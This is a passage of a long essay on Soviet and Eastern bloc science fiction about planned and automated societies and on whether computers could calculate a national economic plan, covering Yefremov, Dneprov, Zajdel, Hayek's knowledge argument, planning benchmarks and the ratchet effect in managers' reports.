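Abalkin returns without permission to find out who he is. A museum holds thirteen small discs from the incubator he came from, each with a sign that matches a mark on one of the thirteen people born from it. When he reaches for his, Sikorski shoots him dead. The novel's title refers to the theory that the Wanderers put a beetle in the anthill merely to see what the ants would do, while another theory compares their act to putting a polecat in a henhouse.

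Sikorski's reasoning is understandable, since even a small chance that a man will set off a catastrophe for all of humanity seems to outweigh his life. But the same reasoning would justify killing all thirteen at any time without evidence of wrongdoing, and the Council's own secrecy had driven Abalkin to do the things that looked suspicious. In later comments, Boris described the death as something that happens wherever there is a secret police, even in the best of worlds.

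*The Time Wanderers* carries the suspicion furthest. Toivo Glumov, a former Progressor, investigates strange events that he takes for the Wanderers' work on humanity. His wife cannot see why good done by strangers should frighten him. He answers that he spent three years bringing other people nothing but good, and that they hated him and had a right to, because the gods had come without asking permission. This is the best case against intervention in the Strugatskys' work, because it applies even when the help succeeds and the helpers mean well, and it comes from someone who has done the job. Arata had told Rumata much the same, that nobody had invited him.

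For the historians working as agents in Arkanar, consent leads to a less comfortable conclusion than the one Glumov draws. Arata complained that they had come, but once they were there he also asked for their weapons, and they refused. If the wishes of the people in care should settle the matter, the historians had a reason to stay at home, but also a reason to help when asked. They came uninvited and then declined the one request they received, so they can't appeal to consent for either decision. They would have to say that Arata did not speak for everyone. That was probably true, but in a country without elections or newspapers they had no way of finding out.

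The events are the work of Ludens, not the culprits Glumov suspected. Ludens are born to human parents but have a capacity that, once awakened, takes them far beyond human intelligence. About one person in a hundred thousand has it. They have been secretly searching for others like them, and the side effects have frightened or hurt some of the people they tested. The Ludens do not want to rule anybody. Most of them find ordinary humans uninteresting and leave Earth.

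The tests show that Glumov has the capacity himself. Although he had feared having it awakened more than anyone had, he lets the Ludens do it. He visits his wife less and less often, and then stops altogether.

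## Other writers of the bloc on planned and automated societies

The Strugatskys began their stories of a communist Earth under the influence of Ivan Yefremov's *Andromeda*, though they implicitly disagreed with it. Yefremov (1908–1972) was a palaeontologist who had won a Stalin Prize in 1952 for founding taphonomy, the study of how dead animals and plants become fossils. He wrote the novel in 1955–56, and a popular science magazine for young readers serialised it in 1957. SF Encyclopedia's *Yefremov, Ivan* describes it as one of the few attempts by a Communist writer to portray Marx's ideal state.

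In Yefremov's distant future, a single nation occupies the Earth. As Chumarova (2015) explains in *Ivan Efremov's Andromeda Nebula*, people live along the thirtieth parallels, where the climate is best. Machines run the factories in the tropics, and a few attendants take short turns there. Everyone changes profession four or five times and can stop work for as long as they like. Resources are still limited, because every starship takes the labour of millions, so somebody has to decide what to build.

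### A society drawn as a brain

When a schoolboy in the novel asks who is in charge, the historian Veda Kong draws circles in the sand. She puts the Economic Council at the centre and links it to four advisory academies, which cover productive forces, the psychology of labour, forecasting, and sorrow and joy. She compares the drawing to a brain. Research and record offices correspond to the sensory centres, and the councils to the centres that connect sensory information. The Economic Council is the "chief inhibition centre", which cuts every proposal down to what the society's resources allow.

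The boy has already pointed out that nobody can undertake anything big without the Economic Council, and Kong admits it. She defends this by saying that each council has the same hold over the others. Even so, the Economic Council's ability to stop any large project gives it a great deal of power, similar to the power Gosplan had over Soviet ministers who needed steel.

Kong adds that people once called this interplay cybernetics out of ignorance, and tried to reduce it to the workings of a simple machine. Yefremov was writing *Andromeda* just as Kitov and his colleagues were getting cybernetics rehabilitated. Although its heroine rejects cybernetics, the novel's planned society, the most attractive in Soviet fiction, has a diagram that Glushkov might have drawn.

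The Academy of Sorrow and Joy sets the standard by which the councils judge their work. It conducts a census of happiness and suffering, adds up the results by age group, and compares them with earlier periods of history. If the figures get worse, the councils try to correct the cause. Kong says that a society is developing successfully only when joy at least balances sorrow. This is a minimum to meet, whereas the CEMI economists wanted an optimality criterion to maximise, so it would not encourage planners to hand out Trurl's nails. But because the census relies on totals, it could show joy ahead overall and still miss a small group of people who are always miserable, unless someone looks at them separately.

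Machines play a modest part in these decisions. Automatic controls steer a starship around meteoroids because human reactions are too slow, but a navigator plots the course. Chumarova notes that computers may propose solutions to the hardest public questions, but people make the final decision. At a meeting of the Astronautical Council, members vote secretly by pressing one of three buttons, and a second machine counts the audience's votes as a check on the council. When a young scientist proposes tilting the Earth's axis to improve the climate, the vote only sends her idea to the whole planet for discussion.

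At the same meeting, the council judges Mven Mass, an official who secretly approved an experiment that killed four people. Evda Nahl, a psychiatrist, first tells the council that she wants to speak for the physicist who designed the experiment because she loves him. She then speaks for the Academy of Sorrow and Joy and presents an opinion poll that favours both men. Nobody objects to her taking both roles. The council clears Mass but bars him from governing posts, and its president resigns because he had supported Mass's appointment.

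This works because Yefremov has filled the hall with people who do not lie or scheme. Only an astronomer, Pour Hyss, speaks against Mass, and the audience covers him in red lights of disapproval. Sergeev (2024), in *Homo novus в утопических проектах советских фантастов*, hears the language of Soviet public denunciations in Hyss's speech, and on that reading Hyss is a portrait of an informer. But because he is the only open opponent, readers never find out how the council would treat an honest one with a good case.

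### Learning to want what the plan allows

Nahl's speech to school leavers explains why people in Yefremov's society argue so little about the economy. She says society had to choose between perishing and submitting to discipline and long training. Her listeners have learned to control their desires, and when they say "I want to", they mean "I know that it can be done". Such people would be easy to plan for, since nobody would want what the Economic Council could not supply.

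Schools bring this about. Children live away from their parents from infancy, and Nahl calls every badly brought up person a reproach to the whole community. The arrangement resembles the Strugatskys' boarding schools, but Yefremov was more open about its purpose. The Strugatskys' Rumata refused to use hypnosis to make the people of Arkanar love work and knowledge. Yefremov's teachers work toward the same result over seventeen years, with the child's cooperation.

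People who dislike this life can leave it. Women who want to bring up their own children must move to the Island of Mothers, and anyone who prefers to work for himself can go to the Island of Oblivion. Some of those who have done serious harm also go there. Residents may return when they wish. Mass worries that the whole order could be undone, because he thinks one or two generations of poor living would destroy its discipline. He recalls reports of other planets where small groups seized power and used science to read thoughts and turn the masses into obedient half-wits.

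Yefremov first estimated that the society in his novel would take three thousand years to arrive, then reduced the estimate to two thousand, and finally removed the date. The date was a delicate matter because the party expected communism soon. In the summer of 1959 an industrial newspaper complained that the novel contradicted Marx and Lenin. *Literaturnaya gazeta*, which had printed the attack on cybernetics in 1952, defended the novel. Moscow publishers were meanwhile preparing it for readers abroad. *The Novel Tumannost Andromedy* (Kremenchutskyi, 2025) lists an English edition from 1959 and French and Spanish editions from 1960.

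### Runaway machines in other people's countries

Soviet magazines were printing warnings about machines in the same years. The best known is Anatoly Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island", from the end of the 1950s. Dneprov (1919–1975) was a physicist who worked for the Academy of Sciences and wrote mostly about cybernetics. In the story, an engineer named Cookling lands on an equatorial island with a reluctant assistant, Bud, apparently on business for the Admiralty. Seven of their ten crates contain only iron, copper and zinc. They spend three days scattering the metal in heaps and burying some of it, then unpack a small mechanical crab that runs on sunlight.

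By the next morning there are two crabs, because the machine eats metal and builds copies of itself. If each crab made one copy a night, there would be 1,024 after ten nights. At ten pounds each they would weigh more than four and a half tonnes, so the ingots soon run out. The crabs then take one another apart for material. Cookling wants this because he is counting on natural selection to breed a better weapon than he could design, one that an army could drop on an enemy to eat its tanks and guns. The last and largest crab kills him for the metal in his false teeth.

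Cookling decided only that the crabs should copy themselves and where the metal should lie. They attacked each other and their maker because of scarcity, without being told to. He could not call them off, so the process could stop only when the metal ran out. Lem's regulator also develops beyond its designers' plans, but people at least try to supervise it. Schlock Value's *"Crabs Take Over the Island" by Anatoly Dnieprov* (2021), a blog review, contrasts the nimble crabs with the lumbering robots of American fiction of the time. Larque Press' *International Science Fiction No. 2* (2018) records that an American magazine printed the story in June 1968.

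The foreign setting was useful to Dneprov because it let an editor treat the story as a satire on Western militarism. A few years earlier, Soviet critics had accused capitalists of wanting metal soldiers without consciences, and Cookling is building them. But the crabs would have run out of metal whoever owned them, even on a Soviet island. It is uncertain whether Dneprov meant his readers to notice this, but his story "Suema" suggests that he did not think the danger came only from generals. The robot in it takes her name from the Russian for "self-improving electronic machine". According to the American anthology *More Soviet Science Fiction*, she goes after her creator with a scalpel to study his nervous system. Like Ilyenkov's thinking ear, she has been instructed to keep learning but not told where to stop.

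Ilya Varshavsky, who was born in 1909, invented a country called Donomaga as a setting for such troubles. EBSCO's *Ilya Varshavsky* describes his tales of Donomaga as dystopian, which was unusual for a Soviet writer, and mentions that the Strugatskys chose his work for an anthology. Donomaga reads as a capitalist state, but because it was invented, Varshavsky did not have to get the details of American life right, and a censor could not easily object that it resembled the Soviet Union too closely. The disadvantage of these settings was that a reader could always conclude that public ownership would have prevented the harm, and Varshavsky could not test that conclusion in a story set in Donomaga.

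### Zajdel's graded citizens

In Poland, Janusz Zajdel (1938–1985), a physicist, dropped that protection almost entirely. *Limes inferior* (1982), whose Latin title means "lower limit", takes place in Argoland, a seemingly free society formed by merging communism and capitalism, where nobody starves. Every citizen carries a Key, an electronic device that recognises its owner and holds his money as points, in different colours for different purposes. Intelligence tests sort people into seven classes, from zero at the top to six at the bottom.

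In Janusz Zajdel's *Limes inferior*, citizens use their ingenuity to beat the system. The hero, Sneer, earns his living as a "lifter", helping clients get into a higher class than they deserve. He deliberately keeps his own official grade well below his ability. The official classes are therefore wrong in both directions, with dull people in high classes and clever people in lower ones. Harder tests would only bring the lifters more customers, and people like Sneer would still score low on purpose. Soviet factory managers had similar reasons to misreport their capacity.

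The computers in Argoland apply citizens' test grades correctly, but the tests have stopped measuring intelligence because so much depends on the result, so repairing the machines would change nothing. Sneer eventually learns that aliens stronger than humanity dictate what Earth's rulers may do. The citizens' own government did not choose the system, and a vote in Argoland could not undo it.

In Zajdel's *Paradyzja* (1984), the writer Rinah Devi travels from Earth to a colony that supposedly orbits a planet, officially to write a book and secretly to find out how an earlier visitor died. Microphones and cameras cover the colony, and computers sift what people say. To evade this surveillance, the inhabitants have invented *koalang*, a language of allusions and poetic associations. A friend who shares the associations can understand a remark about the colour of the sky as a warning, but a computer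 searching for forbidden words finds none. Koalang helps the inhabitants keep dissenting, unlike the language that the state invents in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* to make dissent impossible.

The authorities justify discipline by claiming that the colony is a fragile station surrounded by vacuum, but Devi discovers that it stands on the surface of the planet. The colonists could check the claim with a weight and a spring balance. In a rotating station, the outward push that replaces gravity equals *ω*²*r*, where *ω* is the rate of rotation and *r* the distance from the axis. If the bottom floor were 500 metres from the axis, the weight would read a tenth less 50 metres higher up. On a planet the reading would barely change. The monitoring is powerful only while nobody makes this measurement, so the colony's order is easier to undo than Argoland's, provided that people who learn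 the truth can tell one another.

Zajdel also wrote about protectors in *Wyjście z cienia* (Out of the Shadow), in which aliens occupy the Earth and claim to be defending it against worse aliens. They distribute goods fairly and keep the economy stable, but they close some regions to humans. Polish readers would have recognized the parallel, since Soviet troops were stationed in their country on similar grounds.

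### How far the stories followed politics

Sergeev reads *Andromeda* as an answer to the demand for an alternative to Stalinism after 1953, and he ties Soviet fiction's turn from utopias to dystopias in the second half of the 1960s to the failure of hopes for further reform. He quotes the politician Vyacheslav Igrunov, who remembered enthusiastic communists becoming anti-communists between the autumn of 1965 and the autumn of 1967. Yefremov did most of the work on *The Hour of the Bull*, his sequel to *Andromeda*, in 1966–67. In it, people from his happy Earth visit the planet Tormance, where a dictatorship rules after an ecological disaster.

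After the book edition appeared in 1970, Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, accused the novel of slandering Soviet reality. The authorities dismissed the editor of the magazine that had printed it and banned new editions and even mentions in the press. Editors later advised writers not to describe imagined futures as communist. Boris Strugatsky recalled that this suited him and his brother well enough.

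The dates do not support a simple shift from hope to fear, though. Dneprov's story about the crabs appeared within about two years of *Andromeda*, and Yefremov had already put the planets of obedient half-wits into his utopia. The political changes explain the settings better than the fears. In the 1950s the machines went wrong on an Admiralty's island, in the late 1960s on a distant planet with a familiar kind of ruler, and by 1982 in a city that was half communist by definition.

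Such books sometimes appeared even when politics grew harsher. Zajdel's *Limes inferior* came out while Poland was under martial law and was recognised as the country's best science fiction novel of the year. He had finished *Wyjście z cienia* in 1978, before the strikes that created the Solidarity trade union, but waited five years to see it in print. In East Germany, Johanna and Günter Braun published *Der Irrtum des großen Zauberers* (The Great Magician's Error) in 1972, a year after Honecker had called cybernetics a pseudoscience. They went on criticising social conditions, and for several years readers could buy some of their books only in West Germany. Angela and Karlheinz Steinmüller wrote *Der Traummeister* (The Dream Master), which attacks centralised, unchanging utopias, in the last years of the East German state. It appeared in 1990, after the Berlin Wall had fallen.

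## Whether a national plan could be computed from honest data

A Soviet planning system could have failed as the one in Zajdel's Argoland did, by calculating correctly from false reports. It could also have failed because the calculation was too long for any machine, or because only people on the spot knew the facts it needed. Evidence about one of these problems is little help in judging the others. A faster computer would not correct false reports, and the calculation could take a thousand years even if every manager were honest.

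### The size of the sums

By Alec Nove's count, the Soviet Union had about 12 million identifiably different products in 1983, down to types of ball-bearing and sizes of brown shoe. In the mid-1980s, Gosplan drew up material balances for only about 2,000 goods, and the state supply agency and the ministries brought the number to some 200,000.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, asked how long a computer would take to find the best plan in full detail. The fastest general methods for linear programming were guaranteed to need a number of steps that grew no faster than (*m* + *n*) × √(*m* + *n*) × *n*² × log(1/*ε*), where *n* is the number of quantities to choose, *m* the number of limits, and *ε* the error the planners will accept. If the limits grow in step with the quantities, this bound grows as *n* to the power 3.5, so a problem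 a thousand times larger could take about 30 billion times as long.

A good program on a desktop machine could handle 12 million variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to a buyer in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate quantity for each product in each place. With only a thousand places, the plan has 12 billion variables and would take 30 billion seconds to compute, about a thousand years.

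Accepting a rougher plan would save little computing time, because the time depends on the allowed error only through its logarithm. Calculating only the shadow prices, as Kantorovich's followers proposed, would not help either, because nobody knows how to find them with less work than it takes to find the plan. Many real costs are also nonlinear. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much half empty as full, and no general method finds the best plan quickly when such fixed costs matter.

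The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell had reached the opposite conclusion. In *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (1993), they argued that Western computers of the day could already handle detailed planning, with hours of labour as the unit of account. They relied on a procedure from Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* (1990). The computer starts with an estimate of every output, calculates the shortages and surpluses that would result, corrects the estimate and repeats, much as Gosplan's staff did by hand.

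The procedure is fast because most products need few direct inputs. If each of 12 million products needs a hundred, only 1.2 billion of the table's 144 trillion entries are nonzero, and each round of corrections takes one multiplication per nonzero entry. If every round halves the remaining error, twenty rounds reduce it about a millionfold and take 24 billion multiplications. A machine that does a billion multiplications a second finishes in 24 seconds.

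Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, replied that this calculation only adds up the inputs for an existing plan. Somebody must already have decided how much of every good to make and chosen one recipe for each. In Kantorovich's workshop of 1939, adding up the parts was easy once the engineer knew which lathe would make which part, and the difficulty was in assigning the parts to the lathes. Telling everyone to use the most efficient recipe doesn't help, because a recipe that saves steel may use more electricity, and the better one depends on how much each is worth. Shalizi was right on this point, because although Cockshott's procedure allowed for limited stocks of equipment by steering towards the attainable plan closest to a target list, it took the list as given.

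Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years has held up less well. Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, solved a linear program with 13.6 billion variables in 1,905 seconds, using 76 graphics processors. Their program chooses among plans, as Shalizi demanded, but avoids the methods behind his estimate. In each round it adjusts the quantities to the current prices, then adjusts the prices to the remaining shortages, rather like Kornai's exchange between the centre and the industries. Each round takes little more than a few passes through the nonzero entries.

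Nobody can say in advance how many rounds a problem will need, though. The team generated its record problem artificially, with only about 2 million limits. A Soviet plan with 12 million products in a thousand places needs a balance for every product in every place, or 12 billion limits. The team did not solve one of its test problems, which had just 32 million variables, and an easier version took eight hours. To show that a national plan could be computed, somebody would have to solve a problem with as many links between products as a real economy, including the choice of recipes and the cost of transport. The outlook is good for purely linear plans, but fixed costs are still a serious obstacle.

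### Matching goods to every person

Some critics of planning set the computer the much harder task of working out what each individual should receive. The economist Lucas Engelhardt calculated in 2013 that dividing 80,000 goods among six billion people would take the world's 500 fastest supercomputers 10.5 quintillion years. Cottrell answered in 2021 that a better method would take five minutes on a single machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second.

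Cottrell assumed that the usefulness of one good never depends on another. *Revisiting the Computation Problem* (Cwik and Engelhardt, 2023) objects that a baseball bat is worth more to someone who has a ball. If every good may affect the usefulness of every other, working out one person's satisfaction from *m* goods takes 3*m*² + 2*m* − 1 operations, where Cottrell needed about 4*m*. For 80,000 goods that is 60,000 times as many, so Cottrell's five-minute calculation would take about seven months, or about five hours on a machine a thousand times faster. Cwik and Engelhardt still think computers are too weak, because they believe the real number of goods is far higher and the electricity would run out.

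No economy has ever met this standard. A shopkeeper doesn't know how 80,000 goods interact in each customer's mind, and most pairs of goods have nothing to do with each other. In *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, Samothrakis (2020) instead sorts citizens into groups with similar needs and plans for each group. In his simulations, an ordinary computer could plan 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods. The system would make a new plan every night, and each factory would report how its need for inputs changes with its output. He assumes that everyone wants to cooperate.

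### The machines that Soviet planners had

Glushkov estimated that planning would take 10¹⁶ operations a year, which the machine in Cottrell's example could perform in ten seconds. Soviet planners had no computer of comparable speed. CEMI received a slow machine, a Ural-14B, in 1967.

The BESM-6, one of the best Soviet machines, did about a million operations a second, so it could in principle have done the 24 billion multiplications in under seven hours. But Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2026) report in *Production of Computing Technology in USSR* that factories supplied it with a memory of 32,000 words. The table of inputs would have been more than 30,000 times that size, and the machine would have spent most of its time waiting for magnetic tape. With Gosplan's 2,000 goods, though, the same twenty rounds would have taken 4 million multiplications, or four seconds. So a shortage of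 computing power explains why nobody planned brown shoes by size, but not why the balances for steel were wrong.

The Soviet Union also had very few computers. Bodrova and colleagues, using documents since declassified by the Russian state archives, put its computer output in 1968 at one twenty-second of the American figure and its total computing power at one sixty-fifth. A government decree of December 1967 had called for 24,300 computers by 1975, with 40 new factories and 56 rebuilt ones, but the state then provided far less money than planned. By March 1971, three of the twelve factories due in the five-year plan were nearing completion, and officials had dropped six for lack of funds.

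The computers that did arrive often stood idle. In 1972 a ministry received six of the new R-20 computers and could not start any of them because the manufacturer had delivered them without software. The R-20 also cost 50 percent more than the older and more powerful Minsk-32.

### Facts that nobody can send

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that planners without markets could not calculate sensibly, however much time they had, and would be "groping in the dark". Planners choosing between a railway tunnel and a longer route round the mountain, for example, need a common unit, because the tunnel takes more explosives and the detour more steel. As Cottrell and Cockshott recount, Mises considered three ways of deciding. The first was to compare the options directly, as a farmer does with pasture and hunting, but no single mind can see all the effects of a choice across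 an economy. The second was to count hours of labour, but these leave out the natural resources used and, like Novozhilov's prices, give no way to compare different kinds of work. The third was to use market prices, but machines and ore have these only if separate owners trade them.

Kantorovich's shadow prices answer Mises's argument as he stated it, because they give a common unit for things that nobody owns or sells. But planners calculate these prices from a table that somebody has to fill in.

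The economist Oskar Lange, who later held high office in communist Poland, replied to Mises in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices, see which goods ran short or piled up, and adjust the prices until supply met demand. In an essay published in 1967, he went further, arguing that the computer had made the market obsolete because it could solve the equations almost at once. Cwik and Engelhardt point out that he gave no argument for this speed. He was largely right about it, as later computers showed, but he too assumed that the planners had the equations.

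Friedrich Hayek, Mises's younger colleague, had attacked this assumption in 1945. A foreman may know that one lathe spoils hard steel, and a dispatcher may know that a lorry leaves half empty on Thursdays. Some of these facts change before a report can reach Moscow, and some the foreman could not put into words. In a market he can act on them without telling anyone, and the effects reach other people through prices. In *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, Cottrell and Cockshott summarise the economist Don Lavoie's later version of the argument, which holds that nobody can set up the equations in the first place.

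Hayek's argument applies most strongly to Glushkov's single data bank, and less to the schemes of Kornai and CEMI, which left many facts with industries and enterprises. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, finds it ironic that Kantorovich, who devised a method for planners, is also credited with showing that decentralised production is the most efficient. The Kornai and CEMI schemes still have trouble with novelty, because an enterprise can report what one more tonne of steel is worth for the products it makes, but not for a product nobody has thought of.

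Large companies, like markets, cope with scattered knowledge, and they plan across thousands of workplaces. Shalizi repeats a parable by Herbert Simon, in which a visitor from Mars sees economic life mostly as large organisations with a few market links between them. Shalizi thinks companies can plan on this scale because profit gives them a clear and narrow goal, whereas CEMI never settled on an optimality criterion for the country. He also thinks planners need to learn from what sells and what doesn't, and knows of no substitute for the market that provides this feedback as well.

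Officials withheld some of the missing knowledge. Boldyrev notes that secrecy and censorship kept economic data even from the Soviet mathematical economists. Hayek's argument doesn't cover such data, because an official could have released them.

*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) turns Mises's argument into formal logic and proves that his problem of economic calculation is undecidable. This means no single procedure can correctly determine, for every economy and goal that the formal language can describe, whether some allocation reaches the goal. A procedure may still work for a particular economy with a finite list of goods, because undecidability concerns the whole class of cases. The result also leaves open whether an all-knowing planner could succeed.

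### Whether AI changes Hayek's argument

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI weakens the case for leaving decisions to people on the spot. AI can record know-how that used to exist only in a worker's head, and it lets the centre process far more information. In their model, headquarters therefore takes over decisions from local managers. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with all three.

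This evidence is about companies, which still buy and sell at prices that others help to set. A state that planned everything would have no such outside prices. A company's growth also doesn't prove that headquarters has captured the foreman's knowledge, since the company may be growing for other reasons.

In Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work*, the economist Daron Acemoglu doubts that even an all-powerful language model could deal with the kind of knowledge Hayek meant. But he also doubts that markets will keep knowledge dispersed when a few corporations control the technology. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) describes a model he built with two colleagues, in which people who study a local problem also add to the general knowledge everyone shares, but stop making the effort when AI systems do the work for them. If that happened, a planning centre could collect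 the foreman's know-how once and then find that nobody was producing any new know-how.

A direct test would put a central system in charge of some factories and local managers in charge of similar ones. The system would get only the records that factories actually keep. The test would have to include unexpected shortages and the introduction of new products, because Hayek's argument is about change, and a year without change would favour the central system.

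### A benchmark that gave the planner the table

No one has run such a trial on an economy, but *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) simulates one. Each simulated economy has 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. A planner receives demand figures with an average error of about 3 per cent and uses the table of inputs to calculate what every sector should make. In a simulated market, firms respond to prices over ten rounds. A second market adds stronger measures against price swings and shortages. A separate program scores the results on eleven kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality and corruption, using 25 different sets of weights.

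| Average loss (lower is better) | Planner | Market | Strengthened market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten main economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Five further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |

The planner won in all fifteen economies under every set of weights. An automated search for damaging conditions, such as corruption or transport failures, found none that made it lose. The margin was narrowest in an economy short of capacity, where the planner's loss under the least favourable weights was 96 per cent of the strengthened market's.

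Fernández Salguero then explains why these victories prove little about planning. The program assigns firms to sectors at random, which leaves 61 of the 150 sectors in a typical economy with no firm. No new firm may enter, so those sectors run almost empty for the whole contest. The planner sets an output for every sector without paying to build a factory. It also receives the true table of inputs and a summary of the regions' hidden local information, both of which Hayek thought a centre could not get. The planner's score for violations of rights is fixed at zero, whatever it does.

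In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left 8 per cent of essential demand unmet, while the market left 78 per cent unmet. The planner had a rule that puts essential goods first, and the simulated market had no rationing, reserves or emergency purchases. The result supports that rule, which a market economy could also adopt.

A fair contest would give both sides the same technology, so that firms have to buy their inputs and planners have to wait for new factories. Each participant would have only the information available to a person in that position. Real data from at least one country would replace the random table, and an independent team would design some of the test economies after the competitors had fixed their rules. Fernández Salguero expects a planner to win less often under these conditions.

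### What managers told the planners

Soviet managers earned bonuses for meeting targets, but the targets rarely captured everything planners wanted. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014), an essay on Francis Spufford's historical novel *Red Plenty*, illustrates this with a joke in which a manager judged by the number of items produced prefers ten million defective ones to 9,999,999 excellent ones.

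The industry that was to supply the planners' computers had the same problem. In 1971 it fulfilled 114.4 per cent of its plan by value. But Bodrova and colleagues found that the extra value came mainly from parts that factories delivered to other factories in the same ministry, and from small machines for engineering calculations. The industry made 17 BESM-6 computers that year and only 5 of the 20 planned R-20s, a shortfall that the total did not show.

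Kantorovich's method conflicted with a target of this kind. After the war, he and the mathematician Viktor Zalgaller worked out better patterns for cutting steel sheets at a railway-carriage works in Leningrad. As the story goes, the works wasted much less steel and then missed its scrap metal quota. Each target made sense separately, since steel mills needed the scrap, but together they penalized a factory for saving steel.

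Planners also tended to base next year's target on this year's result, which economists call the ratchet effect. An invented example shows why a manager might hold back output. Each new target is the highest output so far, and the manager earns 10,000 rubles for meeting it and 1,000 for each unit above it. The factory can normally make 110 units a year, but in the third year a late delivery limits it to 105.

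| Year | Eager manager: target and output | Bonus, in thousands | Cautious manager: target and output | Bonus, in thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 and 110 | 20 | 100 and 102 | 12 |
| 2 | 110 and 110 | 10 | 102 and 104 | 12 |
| 3 | 110 and 105 | 0 | 104 and 105 | 11 |
| 4 | 110 and 110 | 10 | 105 and 107 | 12 |
| 5 | 110 and 110 | 10 | 107 and 109 | 12 |

The cautious manager earns 59,000 rubles and the eager one 50,000, although the eager one makes 18 more units. If nothing had gone wrong in the third year, both would have earned the same. Caution is more profitable because a manager who has shown the factory's full capacity has nothing in reserve for a bad year, and constant shortages made bad years common.

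When a manager hides capacity, the computed plan falls short of the best one, and nothing in the plan shows it. The factory in the earlier linear programming example had 24 machine-hours and a best plan worth 21. If its manager reports only 20 hours, the computer recommends 2 batches of each product, for a total of 18. That answer is correct for the reported figures, but it loses a seventh of the possible value.

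In Uzbekistan in the late 1970s and early 1980s, officials reported millions of tonnes of cotton that nobody had grown, and some textile mills took bribes to sign for it. Glushkov's data bank would have exposed a false figure that the buyer's records contradicted, but not one that the seller and buyer had agreed on.

Even without fraud, the data were poor. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016), a blog post that draws on a 1973 book about Soviet planning, quotes a researcher who spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data and the rest on modelling.

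### Whether penalties or ASUs could make reports honest

The benchmark that Fernández Salguero examined includes an experiment on lying, in which 1,500 participants request goods. Each participant's share is their request divided by the average request. An audit estimates what each participant really needs, and the program subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between request and estimate. If the gap exceeds 24 per cent, the program also takes away 38 per cent of the share. Participants who exaggerated lost by doing so on average, and the audit caught 91 per cent of them.

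The result depends on how they lied. They all exaggerated at once, mostly by large amounts, so the average request rose and nobody's share grew much. If one person with average needs asked for 20 per cent too much while everyone else was truthful and the audit estimate was exact, that person's share would rise from 1 to 1.2. The penalty would be 0.42 × 0.2², or about 0.017, leaving 1.18. A Soviet manager who padded a request modestly would have done well under this rule. The experiment also assumes that nobody can bribe the auditor.

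The ASUs might have improved matters by recording stock and output as they changed. Most of them kept accounts, calculated wages, tracked stocks and prepared reports for the ministry, and few were used to decide what to produce. The best-known gains were at the Lviv television factory. Pikhorovich reports that stocks fell there, which is plausible because managers who know what is in the warehouse can keep less in reserve. But there was no similar factory without an ASU for comparison, and those who reported the gains had an interest in the system's success.

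Reporting on ASUs (automated management systems) was also incomplete. Bodrova and colleagues found that an organisation which missed its target for introducing computers received no such target the following year, so it sent no reports on the unfinished work and did not have to answer for it. A manager who disliked the ASU could therefore avoid it by missing the target once.

In *Socialist planning after the collapse of the Soviet Union* (1993), Cottrell and Cockshott treat such failings as defects of one kind of planning and argue that the Soviet collapse does not rule out better designs. The ratchet partly supports their argument, because it comes from a rule for setting targets that planners could drop. But planners who ignore past results need another source of information about capacity, and the managers have that information.

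Independent measurements, such as electricity use or the weight of rail freight, would show how far reports differ from the facts. To find out whether the ratchet causes the difference, planners could promise randomly chosen factories an unchanged target for five years and compare them with the rest. The Soviet government came nearest to this in 1967 at the Shchekino chemical works, south of Moscow, where it fixed the wage fund for several years and let the managers share out part of what they saved by employing fewer people. The works shed about a thousand jobs while its output rose, which suggests how much slack had been hidden under the old rules. The ministry later changed the terms.

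## Who would control the system, and why OGAS was never built

At Shchekino the ministry could take back its promise because it still controlled the works' wages. Glushkov's network would have weakened every ministry's control over what the rest of the government knew about its factories. He tried for almost twenty years to get Soviet leaders to build it. Their answers are the best evidence from the period on whether people in power will give some control to a system they do not own.

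Most of what is known about the meetings comes from the memoir Glushkov dictated when he was dying, which portrays his opponents mostly as fools or intriguers. The historian Alexei Kuteinikov checked the story against declassified government files for his dissertation, *The Project of a Nationwide Automated System for Managing the Soviet Economy* (2011). The records of the highest meetings were still closed, so he could correct some dates but not test most of Glushkov's claims about motives.

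### From office to office

Kitov had already lost his party membership and his post over a 1959 report that proposed such a network. The report also criticised the Defence Ministry, and the commission that condemned the report, led by Marshal Konstantin Rokossovsky, belonged to that ministry. Mamali (2017), reviewing *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters's history of the Soviet networks, calls the proceedings a show trial.

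The generals' reluctance to share outlasted Kitov. In the mid-1960s economists at CEMI asked the Defence Ministry to allow civilian work on a network it was building. According to Baltic Worlds, the ministry replied that it got all the money it asked for and the economists got none, and that if the two cooperated, neither would get any. This was a sensible reason to refuse, and it concerned funding rather than secrecy or distrust of computers.

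Glushkov knew Kitov's story and started with better protection, an order from Kosygin. But the commission he chaired included people who stood to lose from his plan. One was Starovsky, who had turned down Kantorovich's proposals in 1944 and again in the 1950s and now headed the Central Statistical Administration. The commission cut the economic models from the 1964 plan, leaving only the network. Starovsky objected to the network as well, arguing that his agency had been Lenin's idea and was coping well with its work.

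Glushkov called Starovsky's objection demagogy, and its appeal to Lenin was demagogic. Starovsky could have made a stronger case by pointing out that his staff already collected figures from the whole country, and that Glushkov wanted to spend billions on a second system for collecting them before anyone had tried it in a single region.

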